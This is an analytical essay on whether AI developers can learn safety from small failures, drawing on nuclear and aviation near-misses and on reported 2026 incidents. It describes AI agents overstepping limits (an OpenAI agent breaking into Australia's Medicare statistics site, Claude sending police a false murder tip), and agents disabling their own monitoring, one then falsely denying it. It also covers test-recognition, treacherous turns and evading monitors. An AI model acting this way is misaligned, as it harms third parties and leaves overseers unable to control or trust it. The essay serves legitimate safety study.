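Releasing a model in stages is part of a strategy that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. A developer releases a series of AI systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and corrects each one based on the failures people see in use. Supporters hope that developers will learn what they need to know from small failures before large ones become possible.

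### The developers' case

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued in 2023 for putting weaker AI systems into use and learning from them in a "tight feedback loop", to avoid having only one chance to get artificial general intelligence (AGI) right. The company uses AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than people. It favored learning from use because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. This approach would also give people time to adapt and pass laws "while the stakes are relatively low".

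In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* connected the strategy to a view of how AI progresses. If AGI arrived in one sudden jump, developers would learn little about it from earlier systems, and the best preparation would be to treat those systems as more dangerous than they seemed. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. By 2025 it expected a long series of gradually more useful systems, and held that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because experience with each system would help make the next one safe.

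Both documents allow for exceptions. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between benefits and dangers shifted. In 2025 it added that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It said it might restrict a risky model to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed.

Critics doubted that the company would recognize when to change course. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compared the 2023 document to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the 2025 document inclined the company to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). If most of the evidence came from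 use, critics could hardly meet that standard before a release.

Trial and error works only when developers can see a failure and recover from it. The failure also has to resemble the more serious ones they want to prevent, and they have to act on it before those become possible. The nuclear record shows how each of these conditions can go unmet.

| Failures need to be | How this went wrong, or could have, with nuclear weapons |
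|---|---|
| Visible | In 1962 somebody altered the evidence that officers at Malmstrom had rigged their missiles |
| Recoverable | A mistaken launch might leave nobody alive to correct the software, as Thompson warned |
| Representative | The alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed how officers react in quiet years, which may differ from how they react in a crisis |
| Acted on in time | Seventeen years after a test tape caused the Tampa warning, a simulated attack again reached NORAD's live screens |

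### What 77 quiet years can show

The best-known reassurance about nuclear weapons is that there has never been an accidental nuclear war. The rule of thumb applied earlier to aircraft carriers also shows how much this record can prove.

Suppose that the chance of such a war is p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. At any higher p, a clean record would be even less likely. When p is small, the expression is close to e^(−pn), and since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/n.

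The United States and the Soviet Union have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, so by 2026 there had been 77 years without an accidental nuclear war. The 95 percent upper confidence bound on the annual risk is therefore about 3/77, or 3.9 percent. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out a risk of 2 percent a year, at which a war would be more likely than not within 35 years. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 years without an accidental nuclear war.

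Even 3.9 percent is too reassuring, because the years were not alike. In 1949 neither country had missiles that could cross an ocean in half an hour. If nearly all of the danger comes from severe crises, and there have been only five, the record really contains five trials. With so few, the 3/n shortcut is too rough, but the exact formula gives

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45.

Five crises without a war are compatible with a risk of war of up to 45 percent in each. A future crisis might also involve more countries or faster weapons than any past one.

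The record has another weakness if an accidental nuclear war would leave nobody to study it. Imagine 1,000 worlds where the yearly risk of such a war is 3.9 percent and another 1,000 where it is 0.1 percent. After 77 years, about 47 of the dangerous worlds and 926 of the safer ones would have avoided a war. Historians in all the surviving worlds would see the same record, with no accidental nuclear war. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens survival as evidence of safety. Survival may still be a sign of safety, because far more of the safer worlds survive. The problem is also smaller if many people would live through such a war.

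AI developers have far more trials to learn from, but also far more chances for an accident. If a developer checked a billion runs of a model and found no serious incident, the rule of three would put the rate below 3 per billion. A company that made ten billion runs a month could still have up to 30 incidents a month. The calculation assumes that the checks catch every incident; if they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6 per billion.

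### Learning from events that almost happened

Near-misses provide more evidence than disasters because there are more of them. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organizational researchers James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz asked how organizations can learn from rare events. One way is to study a single event in detail, from the viewpoints of many participants. Another is to study near-histories, their term for events that almost happened.

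They reason that what happened is only one of many things that could have happened. A basketball team that wins by one point has played about as well as a team that loses by one point, so someone who looks only at who won will misjudge both. Similarly, two airlines may take identical risks even though only one has had a crash.

March and his coauthors also recognized that people can read a near-miss either as a failure or as proof that the safeguards work, as Sagan later found with the Tampa warning. An organization may settle on one interpretation because everyone finds it convincing, even if it is wrong. To learn from a near-miss, people also have to judge how close it came to disaster, and that judgment may be little better than a guess.

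People often favor the reassuring interpretation of a near-miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, then both at Georgetown University, tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants, some of whom worked for NASA or its contractors, read about the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one whose mission failed.

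In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Those who learned that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage were more likely to drive.

Taking more risk after a near-miss can be reasonable. If people don't know how dangerous storms are, each storm that does no damage is some evidence that storms are fairly safe. But if they already know the odds, they learn nothing new about the risk from a lucky escape, just as they learn nothing about a coin they know to be fair from seeing it land heads once. The rover's operators had estimates of the danger, but lucky escapes still made the risk seem smaller to them.

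*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, found that people became more willing to take risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur. This effect weakened or reversed when the description of the event stressed that a disaster had almost occurred. Most of the decisions were about imaginary situations, so the results can't show how large the effect is inside an AI company. But they suggest that readers may learn less from a report with the words "no harm resulted" than from one that explains what prevented the harm.

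### How pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation is the best-known example of success in learning from near-misses. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

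The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which could not punish them, began running the program. Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of unsafe events. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and warn the people who can correct them. If someone reports an accidental violation within 10 days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the person's license. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

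This arrangement removes some of the obstacles that Sagan found in the nuclear forces, where operators had good reason to hide their mistakes. People have submitted more than two million reports. Over roughly the same period, the worldwide risk of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to calculations by Arnold Barnett of MIT and a coauthor.

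Nobody can say how much of that improvement came from confidential reports, because over the same years engines became more reliable and airliners got devices that warn pilots of mountains ahead. The reports are also voluntary, so their number doesn't show how common a mistake is. Still, the program reveals failures that only the crew would otherwise know about, such as the one that United's pilots survived.

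Flying also suits trial and error unusually well. Near-collisions are frequent, most hurt nobody, and they closely resemble real collisions. An aircraft design may stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one flight applies to many thousands of later ones. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a lesson from one model may not apply to the next.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

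Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that OpenAI had intended the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding them. It found a way to get non-public access to the Medicare site, then ran commands and read internal files, still looking for the statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

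Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The break-in happened early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it internally by August 12, after a review of billions of runs. On September 10 the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

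The agency could repair the flaw, so the failure was recoverable. It was probably also representative, since a more capable agent could respond to an obstacle in the same way and do more damage. But it was invisible to OpenAI for up to 54 days. Staff found it only because a separate July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face had led them to search old records. They took 29 more days to warn the agency.

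OpenAI apologized for the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have handled the response better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

Slow reporting is common outside AI too. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 71 percent of them, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. Some reporting delay is therefore an ordinary failing of large organizations that better monitoring of AI would not fix.

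### The false murder tip

On July 18, a month after the Medicare break-in, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was having the model invent tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

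The model came to a police page about an unsolved murder, with a tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The rule against "anything destructive" had the kind of gap that Smith described in contracts, and the model did not use common sense to fill it.

The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model had sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

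Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is accurate, but in this case a spam filter on someone else's website limited the impact. Dillon and Tinsley's participants tended to treat such lucky escapes as successes. Anthropic was more cautious. It turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and it began changing how it trains its models.

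The two cases also resemble the events before the TWA crash. If OpenAI had noticed the June break-in immediately and told other developers, Anthropic might have restricted its own tests before July 18. A company can also miss the chance to learn from its own incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that all four of Claude's break-ins during security tests happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at the time, instead of in August, it could have checked the partner's other tests for the same configuration error.

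### Would reporting laws have helped?

California's SB 53 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after they discover it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. The table shows what the ordinary deadlines would have been if both laws had covered the two cases.

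| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | June 19 | July 18 |
| Developer found it | By August 12 | September 28 |
| New York's deadline | August 15 | October 1 |
| California's deadline | August 27 | October 13 |
| Developer told those affected | September 10 | October 7 |

OpenAI would have missed both deadlines, while Anthropic would have met California's and missed New York's by six days. Neither law would have shortened the 54 and 72 days the companies took to find the incidents, because the deadlines run from discovery. A strict deadline can even slightly discourage companies from looking for incidents.

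The laws probably would not have covered either case anyway, because California defines a critical incident narrowly and New York's legislators amended their law to follow California's closely. Reports also go to the state government, which would then have to warn an agency in Canberra or a police department in Philadelphia.

New York's shorter limit gives officials more time to act, but developers will know less when they report. Even so, a longer wait does not guarantee an accurate report. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Later that month, the company publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The first report was inaccurate despite four weeks of preparation, so an early warning followed by corrections might have served the agency better.

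A law requiring reports of every near-miss could discourage people from taking part in the reporting system. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues studied reporting in medicine, transport and other fields in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), and they warn that broad or vague requirements can have this effect. They recommend mandatory reports for a narrow group of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms.

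Experts at the London meeting described by The Future Society also favored voluntary channels for near-misses. They added that, without enforcement, reporting documents incidents faster but doesn't prevent them. A neutral body like NASA's could collect AI near-misses and remove the company names before warning other developers. Its job would be harder than NASA's, though, because only a few companies make the leading models and competitors might easily guess which one had sent a report.

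### Failures that allow no rehearsal

The strategy also depends on small failures coming before large ones. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that safety researchers should concentrate on cases where this doesn't happen. Developers will probably fix any problem they can find by trying a design and seeing what goes wrong, so most of the danger lies in problems that this process misses because they arrive too suddenly or nobody notices them. Some AI systems might also conceal their failures.

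A problem can go unnoticed even when nobody conceals it. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap and simple fusion power plant. The design works, but the plant can also be turned into a bomb quite easily, which nobody thought to ask about. The plant passes every test its users apply, so there is no near-miss to learn from before someone builds the bomb.

The usual reply is that AI capabilities arrive gradually, and so do the failures that come with them. A model that could break into a well-defended network will have predecessors that could break into badly defended ones. The incidents of 2026 support this reply, since the agents that broke into real systems did limited damage, and the break-ins gave developers a reason to restrict later agents.

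But steady progress can still produce a sudden change in what a system can do. Suppose, in an invented example, that an attack needs ten steps in a row and a model has the same probability of completing each one. If that probability is 50 percent, the attack succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 percent it succeeds about 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent about 60 percent. Someone who counted only successful attacks would see almost nothing and then a rapid rise. Measuring success on each step would give more warning, but researchers would first have to work out which steps to measure.

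Developers also need time to use the warning. If the difficulty of the tasks that agents can handle doubled every four months, it would have grown by about 60 percent in the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. The warning would then have reached Australia after more capable agents were in use.

The best recent evidence for trial and error comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and monitored what it did. The model got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior,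 and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the following weeks.

In those cases the failures were visible and recoverable, and OpenAI acted before giving more people access. But while the company was learning from these failures, it had not read the logs of a more serious one, the Medicare break-in. It published this account on July 20, a month after the break-in and about three weeks before the break-in first appears in its records.

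Such learning is still useful, because most failures probably give some warning. But Wentworth's argument means that success with visible failures is little evidence about the ones nobody sees. Developers need another way to deal with unseen failures, such as looking for dangerous actions in advance, as Leveson recommends, and making them impossible. Both the Medicare break-in and the false police tip happened during a developer's own training or testing, so these limits have to be in place before the first trial.

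## Does a system pursuing the wrong goal fit the accident model?

When the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the failure served no purpose. The OpenAI model that broke into the Medicare site was looking for statistics it had trouble finding elsewhere. Some AI researchers think this difference limits what accident theory can explain. They are concerned about misaligned optimization, in which a learned system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A system has a goal in this sense if its actions change with the circumstances but keep leading toward the same result, whether or not it has wishes or awareness.

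### Failures with and without an aim

Perrow's accidents begin with failures that aren't directed at any goal. The wreck in the Mississippi could have torn the tanker's hull anywhere, and by bad luck the gash was where a tank met the pump room. Engineers can estimate the danger of such failures from how often parts break and how often two break together.

A capable system with an unintended goal selects actions that serve that goal, so its failures are not random. If a check blocks one action, the system may try others until one works. The actions that succeed will therefore tend to be the ones the checks catch least well. This can happen even if the system has no information about the checks and only repeats what worked before.

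Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent could exceed its permissions in 100 ways. For 99 of them the check fails once in 1,000 attempts, but for the last one it fails half the time. If the agent exceeds its permissions only through random errors, spread evenly over the 100 ways, the chance that an error gets past the checks is

(99 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.5) / 100 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percent. If the agent has learned which way usually works, the chance is 50 percent. Improving the other 99 checks would do nothing about that, while repairing the weak one would bring both figures down to 0.1 percent.

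Passing tests may also be weaker evidence of safety if a flawed model can recognize when it is being tested. Suppose developers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a serious flaw, and that a flawed model would misbehave in 1 out of 100 tests it didn't recognize. If it recognized none of them, 300 tests without trouble would lower the chance of a flaw to about 0.5 percent. If it recognized nine out of ten and behaved well in those, the chance would fall only to about 7.6 percent. If it recognized all of them and behaved well, the chance would stay at 10 percent.

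Redundancy has a similar weakness. Monitors that are alike share some mistakes, and an agent that keeps trying until something works is likely to find an action that all of them miss. The monitors may therefore fail together more often than they did in ordinary tests.

Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* discusses the seals that managers put on containers to show whether anyone has tampered with them. Many people trust an unbroken seal, but a study of 120 types found that every one could be defeated, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspections detecting it. A seal that almost never fails by chance may still offer little protection against someone who wants to open the container.

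These effects depend on how capable the system is. An agent that cannot tell a weak check from a strong one and gets only one attempt is no more dangerous than an agent that makes random errors.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic version of this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an excerpt published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which AI systems gradually take over more work. Now and then a driverless truck crashes or a military drone fires at civilians, and investigators blame the AI systems' errors of judgment. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer.

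Researchers then test a far more capable AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. It cooperates and its results are as good as possible, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals without warning. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn and summarized it as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous."

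The people in this story learn from accidents much as accident researchers would advise, and their conclusion is correct for the trucks and drones. But they wrongly apply it to a different kind of failure. They can infer from the drop in errors of judgment that the systems have become more competent, but not what a more competent system would do with a bad goal.

Bostrom shows that such a turn is possible, not that it is likely. It would come without warning only if the AI concealed its goals well from the start. In the Google DeepMind report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that general capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind them. If they are right, developers will probably see clumsy concealment before skillful concealment. Developers would still have to recognize the clumsy attempts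 as concealment, perhaps quickly, because the assumption allows for very fast progress in calendar time.

### Three ways to get a wrong goal

An objective is misspecified when developers reward the wrong thing. In Bostrom's example, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, so it answers questions well and earns money. When it becomes more capable, it finds a more reliable method: putting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain.

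Much of the accident model still applies here. The flaw is in a specification that people can read before they train anything, and the failure will usually recur under the same conditions, as the racing boat's did. Leveson's method also works, since designers can forbid whole classes of action without predicting each one. But the AI's years of good service are falsely reassuring. Although its helpfulness was genuine, the record covers only the actions it was capable of at the time.

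A system can also learn a wrong goal from a correct objective. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as competent pursuit of an undesired goal that produces good results in training and bad ones in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a video game agent rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin nearly always coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. If someone then moves the coin, a skillful agent may run past it.

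*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. It distinguishes this failure from ordinary incompetence in a new situation, such as an agent getting stuck against a wall. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for incompetence, making the system more capable, can make pursuit of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but if the scoring is biased, they also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

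Testing is good at catching this kind of failure if somebody thinks to vary the right condition. Moving the coin exposes the problem at once, and the agent does nothing to hide it. But, as Smith and Borning described, nobody can list every condition in advance.

The accident model is least useful for strategic concealment, in which a system behaves well because bad behavior would lead people to correct it or shut it down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) distinguishes a misgeneralized goal from a learned optimizer with a different objective altogether, which "may conceal itself by design". Bostrom imagined an AI that malfunctions in an interesting or reassuring way. The engineers shut it down, study the failure and believe they have learned something. They then build a successor with a similar goal and trust it more as a result. Such a near-miss would be misleading, and studying it carefully could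 make the engineers less safe while increasing their confidence.

Correcting the system may also hide the problem. Shah, Irpan and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. The accident model still applies where it does not rely on the system's behavior, as with physical limits on what the system can reach and studies of the people who run it.

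### What recent tests can show

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that researchers had observed some deceptive behavior in leading models by 2025. *OpenAI Pauses Advanced AI Model After Repeated Security Evasions* mentions a study, funded by the UK AI Security Institute, in which reports of AI deceiving people or getting around safeguards rose fivefold from late 2025 to early 2026. People were probably using more agents and watching them more closely, so the increase doesn't show that AI did these things more often per task.

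Controlled tests avoid that problem. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, describes a test that gave models hard or impossible tasks without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. The older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 percent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, questions evidence of this kind. In one test, OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut among difficult security problems. The older model took it most of the time and Astra never did, but in at least half of the cases Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. The result is encouraging if Astra learned to respect limits in general, but nearly worthless if it learned to respect them only when a task looks like a test.

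OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* separates what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. Models of this class could sometimes escape monitoring of their reasoning when researchers instructed them to, although OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions. This difference does not show up in incident records, because a model that can cause harm but is not inclined to has the same clean record as a model that cannot cause harm.

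### The agents that weakened their monitors

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents weakened systems meant to detect misbehavior. On October 3 an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it treated this instruction as a reason to disable the alerts. On October 6 OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's monitoring while moving the program, so that the code would match an example. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the second agent's model as GPT-6 Astra, which had done very well on OpenAI's tests.

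OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, roughly trying too hard to finish a task, but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe.

The benign reading has some support. Each agent had an ordinary instruction that it could have misread, and models also mishandle instructions unrelated to monitoring. In an earlier case that OpenAI described, a model had instructions to post its results only on the company's chat system. It instead followed a public benchmark's rules and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

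Two facts count against the benign reading. Neither agent simply overlooked the safeguards, since both had considered whether to preserve them before weakening them. The false denial is also hard to explain as zeal to finish the job, because the job was already done. The denial may have been an error, since models sometimes misreport their own work, but it is also consistent with concealment.

Investigators could compare how agents treat monitors with how they treat other parts of a program. Suppose agents moving code wrongly drop 2 percent of ordinary components. Carelessness would explain their wrongly dropping 2 percent of monitors as well, but if they drop 10 percent of monitors, something about monitoring is affecting their choices. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. It has also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off,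 and those cases could supply some of the data.

Over-persistence can be a wrong goal even when the motive is benign. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz discussed the long-running model that OpenAI had paused earlier in the year. OpenAI had trained the model to keep working without giving up, and it also persisted against the limits of its sandbox. The model seems to have had no hidden plan and to have failed to learn where persistence should stop.

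In both October cases, an agent was able to change a system meant to catch misbehaving agents. OpenAI is working to make this harder, which is a sensible fix whether the cause was zeal, error or concealment.

### The model as an insider

Nuclear organizations have always faced purposeful threats as well as accidents. Bunn explained in his 2004 reply to Sagan that defending a site against intelligent attackers is harder than protecting it against natural hazards and human error, because attackers may think of a strategy that the designers did not. He recommended exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

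A misaligned model is most comparable to an employee who already has access. According to Bunn and Sagan, insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One database attributes 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry to the guards. Here too, a period without incidents is poor evidence of safety. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider incidents that are unlikely on any given day become very likely over time.

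Sagan's work on redundancy therefore fits this problem better than Perrow's original theory, because it allows for a guard who is working with the thieves. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* builds on normal accident theory by adding people whose behavior depends on one another.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues want developers to train models to have the right goals, and also to treat each model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, in case the training fails. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a model that passes every safety test and misbehaves only in conditions the tests did not cover. It concludes that no test before release can detect such a model, and that developers must rely on monitoring during use.

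That conclusion follows from the survey's definition and isn't a finding about real models, which may recognize some tests and miss others. Monitoring during use has the same weakness as testing if a model can tell when someone is watching.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to the number of guards. Bunn argued that one traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but that one among twenty would hardly matter. A larger force also makes it easier to require two people for any critical task. Both measures depend on most of the guards staying loyal. Twenty copies of one AI model have the same training, so whatever leads one copy to let a harmful action through may lead all of them to do the same.

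A single cause can defeat a two-person rule even when both are people. In a 2004 bank robbery in Northern Ireland, the vault opened only if two managers worked together, so the thieves kidnapped both managers' families. Bunn and Sagan found that specialists underestimated such cases. Groups of insiders committed about 10 percent of the crimes in one database, but nobody in a survey of nuclear security experts rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

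In other ways a model is easier to guard against than an employee. Developers can run it thousands of times in slightly different situations. They can also examine its internals, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. A background check on a person is far less thorough, although researchers still understand only part of what they find inside a model.

Specialists disagree about whether this problem belongs to safety or to security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) classifies misaligned objectives as a safety problem because it defines security as concerning malicious actors, and this problem involves none. Shah, Irpan and colleagues describe the misaligned AI itself as the adversary. The label can affect what a company does. A safety team may count incidents and look for trends, while a security team is more likely to test its own defenses by attacking them.

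### Do current models have goals that last?

The treacherous turn requires a goal that persists from one task to the next, and it is uncertain whether current models have any. A comment on the LessWrong post *OpenAI: How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents* quotes OpenAI's March 2026 statement that it had seen no motivations beyond the original task. Goals are also hard to infer from behavior. In an example from the same discussion, a model received hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, then began replying with hostile and dangerous instructions of its own. According to the post, this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation, while the commenter thought the model was acting out anger and trying to make the messages stop.

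If models have no lasting goals, they can't behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity, which makes Bostrom's scenario unlikely for now. But a goal that lasts for one task is enough to make an agent look for ways around a check, and it was enough for the Medicare break-in. As developers build agents that work for days or weeks, the difference between a long task and a lasting goal will matter less.

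Narayanan and Kapoor have a related doubt, because they expect agents trained to maximize a single objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. The long-running model that OpenAI paused is some evidence that the same trait can make an agent both effective and dangerous. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and its persistence was apparently useful in mathematics but unwelcome in the sandbox.

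### Organizations still decide

A model with a wrong goal does no damage until people train it, connect it to something and let it run. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organizations demand good performance on minor tasks before trusting a system with important ones, so a system that takes commands too literally would fail long before it could cause a catastrophe.

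Developers do sometimes halt training. In August 2026 Mowshowitz quoted a report that OpenAI had paused training of Astra for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

This reply is convincing for misspecified objectives, which tend to produce visible failures like the robot's. It is less convincing for systems that conceal their goals, because they would also perform well on minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that better AI helps developers detect it as well as making it possible. They may be right, but their answer relies on a prediction that detection will improve faster than deception.

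They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that more research could settle it. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth until further measurements resolved the question. But if a model, unlike an asteroid, behaves differently when it is being measured, more observation of its behavior may not settle the question, and researchers will need evidence from inside the model.

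### Accidents, security and incentives

Shah, Irpan and colleagues divide AI risks into categories that help decide which theory to use. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance. In misalignment, the AI knows that its developer did not intend the harm, though they use "know" very broadly. Structural risks come from incentives and culture, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented them. They stress that real cases often mix these categories.

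| Question | Theory it needs | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Did two harmless instructions or updates combine badly? | Accidents | Reconstruct the sequence from the logs |
| Will a check hold against a system that keeps looking for a way around it? | Security | Have a separate team attack the check |
| Do clean tests predict good behavior in use? | Security | Compare cases where the model does and does not recognize a test |
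| Why did a company grant access before its checks were ready? | Incentives | Find out who gained from speed and who could have refused |

Shah, Irpan and colleagues leave mistakes out of their report, partly because they think ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes "extremely unlikely". The nuclear record doesn't justify that much confidence, since 77 years could pass without an accidental nuclear war even if the annual risk were substantial. A developer that thought only about adversaries could still have an accident like the ones Sagan documented.

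The October incidents raise all of these questions. An accident investigator would ask how an instruction about chat messages came to affect security alerts. A security team would ask whether an agent could disable the alerts if it set out to, and whether Astra's good test results had reliably predicted its behavior in use. Neither set of questions would explain why agents had several times been able to launch software with no monitoring. To explain that, someone would have to ask who was responsible for checking and what they stood to lose by delaying the launch.
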